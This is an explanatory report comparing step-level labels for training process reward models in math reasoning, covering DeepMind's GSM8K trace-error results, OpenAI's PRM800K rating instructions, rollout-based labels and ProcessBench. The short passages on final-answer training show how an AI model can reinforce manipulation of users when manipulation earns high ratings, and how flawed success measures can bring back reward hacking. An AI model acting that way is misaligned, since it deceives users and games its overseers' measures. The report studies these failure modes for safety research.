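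DeepMind's labellers also had the worked solution, which should have helped them check arithmetic but may have made them less open to other methods. The researchers at first asked them to write a corrected version of each mistaken step, but found that the corrections sometimes followed the worked solution too closely, even when the model had begun a different, valid approach.

These labels record whether steps are correct and whether the correct answer can still be reached from them. Paid, screened labellers judged finished solutions, knowing both the reference answer and the model's answer. Nobody asked them whether they would have approved of the approach beforehand, and they could not judge it blind because they already knew its result.

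### What the training methods produced

The experiments started from one 70-billion-parameter language model. In the "few-shot" versions, the prompt contained five worked examples, and the model was given no other worked solutions from people. In the "finetuned" versions, the model first learned to imitate GSM8K's worked solutions, and the researchers count this training as process supervision.

Some versions were then trained with reinforcement learning in one of three ways. In final-answer training, the model wrote 96 solutions to each problem and learned from ones that reached the right answer. In ORM training, it learned from the solution that the ORM scored highest. In PRM training, the PRM picked the best of 96 candidates for each next step. At test time, the system wrote 96 solutions and chose one by majority vote or with a reward model.

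To measure trace error, two people checked 200 solutions with correct final answers from each system. The main figure is the average of their verdicts. The lower end of each range counts only solutions that both people faulted, and the upper end counts solutions that at least one of them faulted.

| Training | Choice among 96 solutions | Trace error, % (range) | Final-answer error, % |
|---|---|---|---|
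| Few-shot, final-answer training | Majority vote | 19.8 (7.9–31.7) | 23.5 |
| Finetuned | Majority vote | 11.4 (4.8–18.0) | 22.3 |
| Few-shot, final-answer training | ORM | 12.4 (2.1–22.8) | 16.6 |
| Finetuned | ORM | 4.4 (0.6–8.3) | 14.8 |
| Finetuned | PRM | 3.5 (0.5–6.5) | 14.1 |
| Few-shot, ORM training | ORM | 5.5 (2.6–8.4) | 13.8 |
| Finetuned, ORM training | ORM | 3.4 (0.0–6.8) | 12.7 |
| Finetuned, PRM training | PRM | 3.8 (0.5–7.1) | 12.9 |

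The first two rows contain the main result. Training on final answers gave almost the same final-answer error as imitating worked solutions, although it used one to four tokens (short pieces of text) of supervision per question instead of hundreds. But trace error was 19.8% with final-answer training and 11.4% with imitation. This is direct evidence for the argument that right answers can hide wrong reasoning, which is the only safety argument these labels can support.

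The table gives less support to the idea that low trace error depends on human step labels. The system with the lowest trace error, 3.4%, never trained on them, and few-shot ORM training reached 5.5% with only the five worked examples and no human step labels. The researchers therefore conclude that low trace error requires either process supervision or a reward model that emulates it. The labelled set was so small that they started the PRM from the trained ORM's parameters, so the PRM wasn't fully independent of the ORM.

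The paper emphasizes the fall in trace error from 12.4% to 5.5% when ORM training replaces final-answer training. But if only faults that both labellers found are counted, the rate rises slightly, from 2.1% to 2.6%, so the whole improvement is in solutions on which the labellers disagreed. Uesato and colleagues say that the trace error rates contain significant noise but still show general trends. That seems fair for the large gaps but too optimistic for the small ones.

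### Why outcome labels taught step checking

The ORM reduced trace error even though it was trained only on final answers, perhaps because its predictions tracked the correctness of individual steps. On a separate validation set of 913 steps, its predictions agreed with the human step labels 85% of the time, but with the kind of label it was trained on, whether the solution reached the right answer, only 77% of the time.

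Some of this gap follows from how the labels work. Take a four-step solution that goes wrong at step three. The outcome labels are all "incorrect", while the human labels are correct, correct, incorrect, incorrect. Nothing in the first two steps indicates the later error, so after step two an ORM will probably predict success. That prediction matches the human label but not the outcome label.

This can't be the full explanation, because the ORM was also closer to the human labels on the last step alone. On that step, the two kinds of label differ only when a right answer follows faulty reasoning. The researchers suspect that recognizing correct steps is easier for the ORM than working out the answer internally. This fits the table, where choosing solutions with an ORM cut the finetuned model's trace error from 11.4% to 4.4%, even though every solution measured had the right answer.

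### Why mathematics is a favourable case

Uesato and colleagues warn that this finding may be specific to mathematics, where a wrong step usually leads to a wrong answer. OpenAI likewise said it was unknown how far its own later results would extend beyond mathematics.

Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, give the condition a precise form. Let $\alpha$ be the chance of a right answer after correct reasoning, $\beta$ the chance after faulty reasoning, $p$ the share of attempts with correct reasoning and $\sigma$ the spread of the rewards. Under a common method of training on final answers, with many attempts at each problem, the average training signal is

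$$\frac{(1-p)(\alpha-\beta)}{\sigma} \ \text{for correct reasoning}, \qquad \frac{-p(\alpha-\beta)}{\sigma} \ \text{for faulty reasoning}.$$

If $\alpha$ is larger than $\beta$, training on answers makes correct reasoning more common. If manipulating users gets high ratings more often than serving them well does, $\alpha - \beta$ is negative and the same training reinforces manipulation.

The difference can also shrink towards zero, for example when a model can find the answer without its written reasoning. Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, trained a small model on final answers in 40 puzzle-like tasks. In 19 of them, the answer came to depend less on the written reasoning. A little finetuning on good worked solutions before this training largely fixed the problem, which is similar to DeepMind's contrast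 between few-shot and finetuned models.

Even within mathematics, GSM8K is an easy case. Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *ProcessBench*, had experts with doctoral-level training find the first error in solutions by twelve models. Among solutions with correct final answers, 3.5% had an error on GSM8K, 18.8% on a set of competition problems, and at least 32.2% on each of two olympiad-level sets. Mang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Curing "Miracle Steps" in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards*, examined how flawed solutions reach correct answers. Some divide by a quantity without checking that it isn't zero, some test a few cases and declare a general rule, and some jump to the correct answer after a failed derivation. Memory probably helps explain these jumps. When the researchers made the model answer without reasoning, the right answer was among its top 64 guesses for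 83% of the problems with such jumps.

Outside mathematics, the advantage of step labels is less clear even for choosing good answers. In *Rethinking Reward Models for Multi-Domain Test-Time Scaling*, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2025) found that PRMs beat ORMs in mathematics, but the advantage disappeared across 14 subjects. Another model labelled the steps for those subjects, so poor labels may partly explain the result.

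*Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning* reports the closest modern parallel to DeepMind's ORM finding. In it, a model writes out its check of a solution, labels each step and predicts whether the solution is correct, but is rewarded only for the final prediction. With 3,200 training examples, a small model's score for finding the first error on *ProcessBench* rose from 60.3 to 85.2. On tasks where an agent uses tools over many turns, the same model's accuracy at finding the first error rose only from 43.7% to 49.1%. The researchers attribute the weaker effect to the way agents fail. An agent may leave out an action, gather too little evidence or explore unproductively, so there may be no clearly invalid step to mark.

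## PRM800K: what OpenAI's labellers were asked

DeepMind's labellers looked for the first step that was false or that put the right answer out of reach. In May 2023, six months after that work appeared, Lightman and colleagues at OpenAI released PRM800K, a much larger dataset. OpenAI asked labellers whether each step was correct and whether a smart person might try it. PRM800K therefore comes closer than DeepMind's labels to recording what people think of a method. But each labeller had to combine that opinion, a judgement of correctness and a few other things in a single rating.

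The problems come from MATH, a collection of high-school competition problems much harder than those in GSM8K. A model based on GPT-4 wrote the solutions, one step to a line. Checking the solutions takes some training. In a talk that OpenAI posted in July 2023, Hunter Lightman said the team ended up recruiting PhD students in mathematics and physics who wanted a job similar to a teaching assistant's, with slightly better pay.

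### How the labelling worked

OpenAI collected the ratings in two phases. In phase 1, the model generated several candidates for the next step and the labeller rated each one. The solution then continued from a randomly chosen good candidate, but if every candidate was bad, the labeller could write a step instead. This was slow, and many solutions got stuck in long runs of reasonable steps that made no progress. Phase 1 produced only about 40,000 labels, or 5% of the total.

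In phase 2, the model wrote whole solutions beforehand. Labellers rated the steps in order and stopped at the first bad one. In each of ten rounds, the researchers scored a large batch of solutions with their best PRM so far and sent labellers the highest-scoring of those with wrong final answers. If a solution scores well but its answer is wrong, the PRM must have scored at least one step incorrectly, so a human rating of that solution should provide useful training data. After each round, the researchers retrained the PRM on all the data.

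This selection makes PRM800K an odd sample of mathematical reasoning. In phase 1, 85.1% of solutions reached the right answer, but in phase 2 only 13.2% did. Trace errors can occur only in solutions that reach the right answer, so the dataset has few chances to contain them, although these errors matter most to the argument about wrong reasoning behind right answers.

Labellers gave 1,085,590 ratings on 101,599 solutions. The researchers excluded ratings used for quality control and those from tasks that labellers could not complete. That left about 800,000 ratings on 75,000 solutions to 12,000 problems.

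Stopping at the first error saves money but leaves a lot of text unlabelled. *LLMs cannot spot math errors* (2025) reports that the PRM800K solutions used in its experiments have a median length of 12 steps, and that the median position of the first error is step 5.

### Great, Okay and Bad

Lightman and colleagues published their instructions to labellers with the data. In phase 2, labellers rated a step Great, Okay or Bad, which the data files record as 1, 0 and −1. A Great step had to meet four requirements.

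| Requirement | What the labeller checked | What it concerns |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | Nothing in the step is wrong. | Step correctness |
| Verifiable | The labeller can confirm it in about 30 seconds, perhaps with a calculator or a quick search, but without pencil and paper. | Readability |
| Appropriate | It fits the steps before it, or points out a mistake in them. | Mostly step correctness |
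| Insightful | A smart person might reasonably try it, even if it turns out to be the wrong direction. | Approval of the method |

The requirement to be insightful is the closest PRM800K comes to advance endorsement. OpenAI told labellers that it wanted the model to learn to recover from attempts that don't work out. A labeller following these instructions could rate the search for whole-number factors of x² − 2x − 13 as Great, because it is sensible to try and its failure is not obvious at the start. Under DeepMind's rule, the same search could have counted as a major mistake.

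But "might try" is a low bar, since a teacher can agree that a bright student might attempt something without recommending it. The instructions also direct labellers to consider what people in general might do, while the safety arguments depend on whether a particular person, with particular knowledge, approves.

One fault was enough to make a step Bad, and the listed faults were also of different kinds. Some steps made false statements. Others were badly written, containing gibberish or referring to a picture that wasn't there. Others had a faulty method, such as proposing something unreasonable for the problem, heading into an obvious dead end, going in circles or continuing a repetitive pattern. A true step could therefore still get −1 because the labeller thought it was a foolish thing to do or needed a sheet of paper to check it.

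OpenAI asked labellers to rate a step Okay if it was correct and reasonable but added nothing. In one of its examples, the problem is to find the last digit of 2^10000. A solver might start by listing powers of 2 and noting that they end in 2, 4, 8, 6, then 2 again. The first few lines are Great because they reveal the pattern. If the solver keeps listing powers without remarking on the pattern, the labeller should switch to Okay somewhere between 2^6 and 2^10. Every line is true, so the change in rating reflects only the labeller's view of the solver's progress.

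OpenAI left the exact point to the labeller's judgement and told labellers they need not be "100% systematic" about such grey areas. Labellers also had an Unsure option, to be used sparingly, for anything the instructions did not cover.

### Two definitions of "neutral"

"Let's Verify Step by Step" calls the three ratings positive, neutral and negative, and gives two definitions of neutral. In the main text, a positive step is "correct and reasonable" and a negative step is incorrect or unreasonable. Neutral is for ambiguous cases, such as a subtly misleading step or a poor suggestion that is technically valid. In Appendix D, a neutral step is appropriate, reasonable, correct and easy to verify. A positive step also makes progress towards the solution, and a step that fits neither description is negative.

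These definitions give different ratings to quite ordinary steps.

| Step | Main text | Appendix D | Phase 2 instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| A restatement of the problem | Positive | Neutral | Okay |
| A valid suggestion that is unreasonable for the problem | Neutral or negative | Negative | Bad |
| A sensible attempt that fails | Positive | Neutral, unless trying counts as progress | Great |

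Labellers worked from the instructions, so these are the best guide to what they did. The instructions match Appendix D on restatements and the main text on sensible attempts that fail. A 0 more often marks a harmless step that didn't help than a labeller's doubt, though anyone who knows the dataset only from the main text would read it as doubt.

### Factoring 20! and 200,000

OpenAI's description of the released data includes one labelled solution. The problem is to find the greatest common factor of 200,000 and 20!, the product of the whole numbers from 1 to 20. The reference solution factors both numbers. Since 200,000 = 2⁶ × 5⁵, and 20! contains 2¹⁸ and 5⁴, the greatest common factor is 2⁶ × 5⁴ = 40,000.

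The labeller rated three steps of the model's solution, and then four alternatives to the faulty third step.

| What the model wrote, in brief | Rating |
|---|---|
| Step 1: I want the largest whole number that divides both. | 0 |
| Step 2: One way is to factor both into primes and look for common factors. | 0 |
| Step 3: 200,000 = 2⁵ × 10⁴ = 2⁹ × 5⁴. | −1 |
| Alternative: A factorial is a multiple of every number up to its own. | 0 |
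| Alternative: Use a factor tree for 200,000, which gives 2⁹ × 5⁴. | −1 |
| Alternative: Use a factor tree for 200,000. | 0 |
| Alternative: 20! is divisible by every prime up to 20. | 0 |

The third step is false, because 2⁵ × 10⁴ is 320,000. The rest of the solution builds on the error and gives 320,000 as the greatest common factor, which cannot be right because it is larger than 200,000. The thirteen steps after the error, including a correct count of the eighteen factors of 2 in 20!, have no label.

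Two of the alternatives propose the same method, a factor tree for 200,000. The one that only proposes it gets 0, while the one that also writes out a false factorization gets −1. The difference in rating can only come from the arithmetic, so the −1 here marks an error and doesn't show whether the labeller liked the approach.

The 0 for step 2 is harder to interpret. Factoring both numbers is the right plan, and the reference solution uses it. Under the instructions, labellers should count a reasonable thing for a smart person to try as insightful, so the step could well have been rated Great. Perhaps the labeller thought the plan too obvious to count as progress. Step 1, which only repeats the question, also got a 0, so someone searching PRM800K for methods that people endorsed couldn't use these ratings to distinguish the plan from the restatement.

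### An incomplete solution to x² + x = 0

An example in the instructions shows how labellers were to treat final answers. The problem is to solve x² + x = 0, whose solutions are 0 and −1. The solver first rewrites the equation as x(x + 1) = 0, which is Great. The solver then says that if x is not 0, dividing by x gives x + 1 = 0. This step is also Great because nothing in it is wrong, or perhaps Okay because it leaves unclear what happens when x is 0. The final answer, x = −1, is Bad because it omits the solution x = 0.

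No line contains a false calculation, and −1 is a solution, but the last step is wrong as an answer to the question because it implies that the work is finished. OpenAI also gives a proof version, in which the solver has to show that the solutions are integers. Ending with "−1 is an integer, so we are done" is Bad, but the ending is Great if the solver adds that the remaining case, 0, is also an integer.

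Labellers judged a step's correctness by whether it followed from what came before. A final answer had to be correct and follow clearly from the reasoning. A solver who jumped to the right number after an incomplete argument should therefore have received −1 for the last step, whereas an ORM's training label would have been positive throughout.

### What the labellers knew

OpenAI showed labellers the correct final answer to each problem because it could help them notice their own misunderstandings. Unlike DeepMind's labellers, they did not see a reference solution, because Lightman and colleagues did not want to bias them towards one way of solving the problem.

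In phase 1, labellers can hardly have seen later steps, because the next candidates depended on which of the current ones was chosen. In phase 2, the whole solution already existed, but Lightman and colleagues do not say whether the interface hid the lines below the one a labeller was rating. A labeller who could see those lines, and who had the true answer, could tell before rating the first line that a solution's final answer was wrong.

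Even with the later lines hidden, labellers who rated solutions for a few weeks would have noticed that about seven in eight went wrong. This may have made them quicker to call a doubtful step Bad, though nobody seems to have tested it.

The ratings show that labellers did not simply judge each step by whether the final answer was correct. In phase 2, they marked 74.1% of the rated steps correct, although the great majority of the solutions were wrong. Labels based on final answers would have made nearly all of the rated steps negative.

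The labellers knew the reference answer. This doesn't affect the argument about tampering, because nothing the solver writes can change that answer. It probably helps labellers judge whether steps are correct, since they are more likely to notice their own mistakes.

Seeing the answer affects endorsement more than it affects judgements of correctness. The paper's picture of the labelling interface shows a problem about a fraction equal to 2/5 whose denominator is 7 less than 3 times its numerator, with the answer, 14, printed underneath. Suppose a solver opened with "Let's try 14 as the numerator." The method is poor whether or not the labeller knows the answer. But a labeller who knew it might find the step insightful, and the step is quick to verify because the denominator is then 35. Without the answer, the same labeller would see an unexplained guess and might reasonably ask why the solver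 hadn't written an equation.

A test with a language model as the judge suggests that definitions and answers together can have a large effect on judgements. *VersaPRM* (2025) adapted OpenAI's criteria into a prompt that asked the model to find the first bad step in solutions from many subjects, with the true answer supplied. The researchers checked a small sample by hand and agreed with the model on 83% of the solutions it had passed. When they removed both the definitions and the answer, agreement on those solutions fell to 7%. Because they removed the two together, it isn't clear which one mattered. People may also depend on the answer less than that model did.

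### Quality checks and a doubtful audit

Before phase 2, every labeller had to rate 30 test questions in which the researchers had already marked the steps that could reasonably be called incorrect. OpenAI admitted only those who agreed with the researchers at least 75% of the time, about the same threshold DeepMind used. It also mixed 10 to 20 such problems into each round, removed labellers whose performance declined too much, and used common mistakes to prepare training material.

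These checks tested whether labellers could tell Bad steps from all others. They would not have caught a labeller who chose between Great and Okay almost at random, so judgments of insight and progress were checked the least.

DeepMind published how often pairs of labellers agreed, but Lightman and colleagues give no such figure for PRM800K. *Efficient PRM Training Data Synthesis via Formal Verification* (2025) describes high agreement on step labels as difficult to achieve, and the instructions' tolerance for grey areas probably made it harder.

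The closest thing to a later audit of PRM800K is a passing remark in *VersaPRM*, which puts the dataset's accuracy at around 80%, citing only a discussion on the dataset's GitHub page. Without a description of the sample or of who checked it, that figure is little better than hearsay. To audit the labels properly, researchers would first have to decide whether a −1 on a true but unreasonable step counts as a labelling error, and then have experts re-rate a random sample.

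### From ratings to scores

Lightman and colleagues trained their PRM to predict all three ratings. For each step $t$ it gives a probability of positive, neutral and negative, written here as $p_t^{+}$, $p_t^{0}$ and $p_t^{-}$. To score a whole solution of $T$ steps, the researchers counted neutral as positive and multiplied the results:

$$\text{score} = \prod_{t=1}^{T}\left(p_t^{+} + p_t^{0}\right) = \prod_{t=1}^{T}\left(1 - p_t^{-}\right).$$

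The two forms are equal because the three probabilities add up to one. The second form contains only the probability of a negative rating, so the score ignores whether labellers chose Great or Okay. It still counts the steps they rejected as unreasonable, but doesn't separate them from steps that were false or unreadable.

Multiplying also penalizes length slightly. If every step has a 98% chance of passing, a ten-step solution scores 0.82 and a twenty-step one 0.67.

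The researchers also tried counting neutral as negative, and using the lowest step score instead of the product. The four combinations solved between 77.4% and 78.2% of the test problems. So how neutral steps are counted hardly matters for picking solutions with correct answers, but this comparison doesn't test whether it matters for picking well-chosen methods.

Two attempts at one problem, both printed in the paper, give some idea of what the PRM learned. The problem is to find an odd number t, between 0 and 23, for which t(t + 2) leaves remainder 1 when divided by 23. In the successful attempt, the solver rewrites the condition so that (t + 1)² must leave remainder 2, tries 3 for t + 1 without success, tries 5, and eventually reaches the right answer, 17. The PRM accepted every step, including the failed guess, in line with the intent of OpenAI's instructions.

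In the unsuccessful attempt, the solver replaces t + 2 with t − 21, which is valid because the two differ by 23. The solver then says the expression looks simpler, but gives a reason that makes no sense. Lightman and colleagues call the justification strange and note that the PRM did not flag it, though it did catch the false factorization in the next line. Two examples chosen by the researchers are weak evidence, but a PRM would be expected to behave this way if it had learned more about errors than about good judgement.

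### The 78.2% result

The main test used 500 MATH problems held out of training. The model wrote 1,860 solutions to each problem, and each selection method chose one. Lightman and colleagues report that the PRM's choice had the right final answer on 78.2% of problems, compared with 72.4% for the ORM and 69.6% for a majority vote. This was a record in 2023, though current models score far higher.

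The two reward models were trained on different solutions. The ORM's training set was about ten times larger and sampled uniformly from the model's output, while the PRM's contained many convincing solutions with wrong answers. For a fairer comparison, the researchers used the large PRM in place of human labellers and trained much smaller reward models on identical sets of solutions. Some were trained on the large PRM's labels for each step, some on its label for the whole solution, and some on a check of the final answer.

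Step labels worked best at every dataset size. Whole-solution verdicts from the large PRM came next, ahead of final-answer checks, presumably because they did not reward bad reasoning that happened to reach the right number. Part of the advantage of process supervision in this setting therefore comes from catching errors in the reasoning, and the rest from showing the small model where a solution went wrong. In the same set-up, labelling convincing wrong answers was estimated to be about 2.6 times as efficient as labelling solutions chosen at random.

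The PRM also did best on recent science and mathematics exams that the model could not have seen in training. Choosing from 100 solutions, the PRM got 72.9% of answers right, compared with 63.8% for the ORM and 61.3% for majority voting.

All these figures count correct final answers, and nobody measured whether people would endorse the methods in the chosen solutions. DeepMind at least had people check the reasoning behind correct answers. Because OpenAI did not use the scores for reinforcement learning, the experiments can't show whether a model trained on them would learn to write steps that labellers approve of or steps that only avoid a −1.

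### Correctness labels or endorsement

In the note that accompanies the PRM800K data, OpenAI calls the ratings "step-level correctness labels", but in the paper and its announcement, it describes the reasoning that process supervision encourages as "endorsed by humans".

The instructions show that "correctness labels" is too narrow a description, because labellers could reject a true step as unreasonable and could praise an attempt that failed. "Endorsed" is too generous, because it meant only that a labeller found no fault with a step, usually in a solution that had already failed, and while able to see the answer. To record endorsement in the sense the safety arguments rely on, OpenAI would have had to ask about the plan separately from its execution, before anyone carried it out, and record the reply separately.

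PRM800K has no human labels for the type of error, as *LLMs cannot spot math errors* notes, so a −1 for bad arithmetic cannot be told apart from a −1 for a bad idea. *Error Typing for Smarter Rewards* (2025) tried to convert the ratings into separate scores for mathematical accuracy, consistency with earlier steps and overall correctness. It could treat steps rated 1 or 0 as free of errors, with 0 marking a step that was not the best choice, but the −1 ratings did not contain enough information to fill in the three scores.

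Most later users treat the ratings as judgments of correctness. *Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning*, for example, uses them as the human standard for grading labels that a program produced. Most −1s probably mark real errors, so this is a fair approximation. But if the program accepts a correct step that a labeller rejected as silly to try, the comparison counts the program as wrong.

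## Step labels computed by sampling or by a model judge

Few research groups can afford to pay people to rate hundreds of thousands of steps, so since 2023 many have used a program to label them. The program either has a language model finish the solution from each step several times and counts the right answers, or asks a language model whether each step is correct. Researchers use the term PRM for models trained on either kind of label and for models trained on human ratings.

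### Counting rollouts

The best-known labels of the counting kind come from Wang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Math-Shepherd*. They define the quality of a step as its potential to lead to the correct answer. To measure it, a language model called the completer reads the problem and the solution so far, then writes $N$ continuations. A program compares their final answers $a_1, \dots, a_N$ with the reference answer $a^*$. The soft label is the share of continuations that match, and the hard label is 1 if at least one of them does:

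$$y_{\text{soft}} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N}\mathbf{1}[a_j = a^*], \qquad y_{\text{hard}} = \begin{cases}1 & \text{if } a_j = a^* \text{ for at least one } j,\\ 0 & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

Wang and colleagues used eight continuations and trained their PRM on the hard labels.

An invented example shows what these labels can do. The problem is to count the whole numbers from 1 to 100 that are divisible by 2 or 5. There are 50 multiples of 2, 20 multiples of 5, and 10 multiples of both, so the answer is 50 + 20 − 10 = 60.

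One solver begins, "There are 50 multiples of 2 and 20 multiples of 5, so 70 numbers qualify." This is false, but six of the eight continuations subtract the ten numbers counted twice and reach 60. Another solver begins, "A number fails to qualify exactly when its last digit is 1, 3, 7 or 9." This is true, and it's a neat approach, because 40 numbers have those last digits and the other 60 qualify. But the completer is weak at this kind of argument, and all eight continuations answer 40, which is the count of numbers that don't qualify.

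| First step | Is it correct? | Continuations reaching 60 | Soft label | Hard label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "... so 70 numbers qualify" | No | 6 of 8 | 0.75 | 1 |
| "... last digit is 1, 3, 7 or 9" | Yes | 0 of 8 | 0 | 0 |
| The last-digit step again, with a stronger completer | Yes | 8 of 8 | 1 | 1 |

The labels in the first two rows are the wrong way round as judgements of correctness, but they are reasonable as success estimates because they describe how this completer tends to finish. With the stronger completer, the label of the last-digit step changes from 0 to 1, although the step itself is the same. No person has read or approved either step. A teacher might well prefer the last-digit method, but the procedure cannot record that preference.

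Rollout labels are similar to the outcome labels in DeepMind's experiments, which amount to a single rollout. Sampling eight new rollouts from each step makes the estimate less noisy and helps show where a solution's chance of reaching the reference answer dropped sharply. But whether a label is high or low still depends only on matching that answer.

The hard label also depends on how many continuations the completer writes. If the completer has a 10% chance of success from some step, at least one of $N$ continuations will succeed with probability $1 - 0.9^N$. This is 34% for four continuations, 57% for eight and 81% for sixteen. More sampling improves the soft label but pushes the hard label towards 1 wherever success is unlikely but possible. *Math-Shepherd* checks its labels against 160 steps that the researchers marked by hand. With four continuations, the hard labels were right 86%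 of the time, but false positives became a problem as the number of continuations grew.

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Entropy-Regularized Process Reward Model*, proposed a label that lies between the hard and soft versions. If a share $q$ of sixteen continuations succeeds, the label is

$$\frac{1}{\eta}\ln\left(1 - q + q\,e^{\eta}\right),$$

where $\eta$ is a positive constant. For $\eta$ near zero this is the soft label, and for very large $\eta$ it approaches the hard one. With $\eta = 2$, a step from which half the continuations succeed gets 0.72. The formula assumes that the continuations come from the model as it was before reinforcement learning. If they come from the fully optimized model, $\eta$ has to change sign to give the same reward, so the right formula depends on which model does the sampling.

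Rollout labels help models get more right answers. Wang and colleagues used theirs to train Mistral-7B, a small language model, with reinforcement learning. Its accuracy rose from 77.9% to 84.1% on GSM8K and from 28.6% to 33.0% on MATH. Also using the PRM to choose among the trained model's solutions raised accuracy to 89.1% on GSM8K and 43.5% on MATH. Reaching the reference answer is a sound goal in school mathematics, but where the measure of success is flawed, labels based on later success can reintroduce reward hacking.

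### What *ProcessBench* marks

To test whether a PRM can detect wrong steps, researchers need solutions in which somebody has marked them. Zheng and colleagues built *ProcessBench* for this purpose. It contains 3,400 solutions, each labeled with the position of its earliest wrong step or as having none.

One of the problems asks for a whole number n from 0 to 180 such that cos n° = cos 568°. The solution correctly subtracts 360° to get 208°. It then replaces 208° with −28° by claiming that cos θ equals cos(180° − θ), although the two have opposite signs. The next step correctly states that cos(−28°) equals cos 28°. The label gives the position of the false identity and doesn't cover anything after it.

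Zheng and colleagues asked annotators to look for mistakes in calculation, logic and concepts, and for missing conditions or justifications. The annotators could also draw on their own expertise and did not have to record the type of error. Unlike OpenAI, Zheng and colleagues did not ask them whether a smart person might try a step, so these labels are about as close to plain step correctness as human labels get.

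Step correctness can be difficult even for experts to judge. The annotators had doctoral-level training in mathematics, yet they hesitated over solutions when they weren't sure how to solve the problem themselves. The researchers therefore gave them reference solutions as well as answers, though OpenAI had decided against providing reference solutions for fear of bias. Three experts marked each solution, and up to two more joined if the three disagreed. The researchers discarded a solution if no three experts gave the same verdict, which removed about 30% of the solutions. The first three experts had agreed on only 47.8% of the faulty solutions kept from Omni-MATH, the hardest of the four problem sets.

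Among solutions that reached the right answer, the share containing a wrong step rose from 3.5% on GSM8K to 51.8% on Omni-MATH. Open models from 2024 wrote these solutions, so the rates are weak evidence about current models, and discarding the disputed cases may have changed the rates.

Zheng and colleagues cite these rates against rollout labels. A continuation that reaches the right answer counts as a success even if its reasoning is wrong, and right answers with wrong reasoning were evidently common on hard problems. They also object that the labels depend on the model that wrote the continuations, and so may not apply to steps written by other models.

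### Sampled, model-judged and human labels compared

Zhang and colleagues, from the same team at Alibaba, trained 7-billion-parameter PRMs on four sets of labels. The first was the public *Math-Shepherd* data. For the second and third, they labelled 860,000 of their own solutions, once with rollouts and once with a larger language model, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, as judge. The fourth was PRM800K.

The researchers tested each PRM in two ways. *ProcessBench* measures how often the PRM finds the first error in a faulty solution and how often it accepts an error-free one. The score is the harmonic mean of these two accuracies (an F1 score), so a PRM that accepts everything scores zero. In the other test, the PRM chose one of eight solutions to each problem, and the researchers counted how many of the chosen solutions had the correct final answer.

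| Training labels | Solutions | *ProcessBench*, average | GSM8K part | Omni-MATH part | Right answers, best of 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rollouts, public data | 440,000 | 28.9 | 62.5 | 7.7 | 64.3% |
| Rollouts, new data | 860,000 | 40.1 | 74.0 | 19.8 | 65.9% |
| Model judge, new data | 860,000 | 46.5 | 60.9 | 36.1 | 65.3% |
| Humans, PRM800K | 264,000 | 56.5 | 68.2 | 44.3 | 64.9% |

Human labels were the best for finding errors, with the least data. But they came from PRM800K, which covers different problems and solutions, so the labels may not be the only reason for the difference. The judge and the new rollouts can be compared more directly because both were used to label the same solutions. The judge's labels did better on average, but on GSM8K the rollout labels did better than both the judge's and the human labels.

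On Omni-MATH, the PRM trained on the new rollouts found the first error in only 12.1% of faulty solutions and accepted only 54.4% of error-free ones. With the judge's labels, the figures were 22.3% and 95.4%. The counting example suggests that this gap arises because, on hard problems, a completer often fails to reach the right answer from a correct step, which gives the step a low label, and can also reach the right answer through bad reasoning. Both should happen less on GSM8K, where the completer usually reaches the right answer through sound reasoning.

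*ProcessBench* favours labels that mark first errors, because its annotators marked first errors. A PRM that predicted success perfectly would lose points for accepting a false step that the solver was sure to correct. Choosing the best of eight solutions favours success estimates, and the new rollouts did best on that test. But the differences were small, and a simple majority vote, at 66.2%, beat all four PRMs.

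The 259 Omni-MATH solutions with right answers and wrong steps are a more revealing test of the argument about hidden errors. The PRM trained on the public rollout data located the error in 1.2% of them, while the one trained on PRM800K located it in 28.2%. An ORM would be expected to miss such errors, but catching them is one of the main reasons to use a PRM.

Zhang and colleagues also found that PRMs trained on rollouts chose solutions best when they used only the last step's score, which amounts to using the PRM as an ORM. PRMs trained on labels from humans or the judge did better with the product of all the step scores or the lowest one. The result for rollouts makes sense because a success estimate at the last step already takes the whole solution into account.

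### The consensus filter

Zhang and colleagues then combined the two automatic methods. They kept a solution only if the rollouts and the judge placed the first error at the same step, or both found none. About 40% of the solutions met this condition. A PRM trained on these did much better on *ProcessBench* than one trained on all the rollout labels, and about as well as one trained on all the judge's labels. In that trial, the rollouts helped select good training examples, but there is little sign that they improved on the judge's labels.

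The filter would discard a solution that began with either of the first steps in the counting example, because a competent judge would reject "70 numbers qualify", which the rollouts passed, and accept the last-digit step, which the rollouts failed. Step correctness and the success estimate agree on most of the remaining solutions, so it matters less which of the two the label was meant to record. However, the PRM is then trained on few cases where they differ.

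In a larger run, the filter cut 3 million solutions to 1.5 million. Before filtering, it made little difference whether the researchers trained on hard or soft labels, but afterwards hard labels were clearly better. They suggest that soft labels hurt a PRM's training by giving many entirely correct steps a value below 1. They also tried requiring more than one success in eight before calling a step correct, and results got worse as they raised the requirement. Both findings make sense if the aim is to recover step correctness, since a valid step can easily have a low chance of success.

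The finished 7-billion-parameter PRM scored 73.5 on *ProcessBench*, compared with 56.5 for a PRM trained on the human labels in PRM800K. It also located 56.0% of the errors in Omni-MATH solutions that reached the right answer. Training on automatic labels can therefore produce better error detection than training on PRM800K, at least when there are far more automatic labels and a model judge has checked them.

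### What a model judge reads

In Zhang and colleagues' pipeline, the judge receives the problem and the whole solution, divided into numbered paragraphs, but not the reference answer. It is prompted to go through the paragraphs in order, recalculating where necessary, and decide whether each is "logically and mathematically valid". When it finds an error, it must explain the cause, suggest a correction, skip the remaining paragraphs and declare the solution incorrect.

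The judge therefore has the solution's final answer but must check for itself whether it is correct. The prompt covers validity, not whether the approach was worth trying. If the judge accepts the search for whole-number factors of x² − 2x − 13, that means only that it detected no error in the search.

Gadetsky and colleagues (2026) use a judge that writes no analysis at all. They place a plus or minus sign after each step and read off the probability that a language model gives to each sign. Suppose a solution has three steps and the model gives a plus sign probabilities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.3. The four possible verdicts then have these scores:

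| Verdict | Calculation | Score |
|---|---|---|
| First error at step 1 | 0.1 | 0.100 |
| First error at step 2 | 0.9 × 0.2 | 0.180 |
| First error at step 3 | 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.7 | 0.504 |
| No error | 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.3 | 0.216 |

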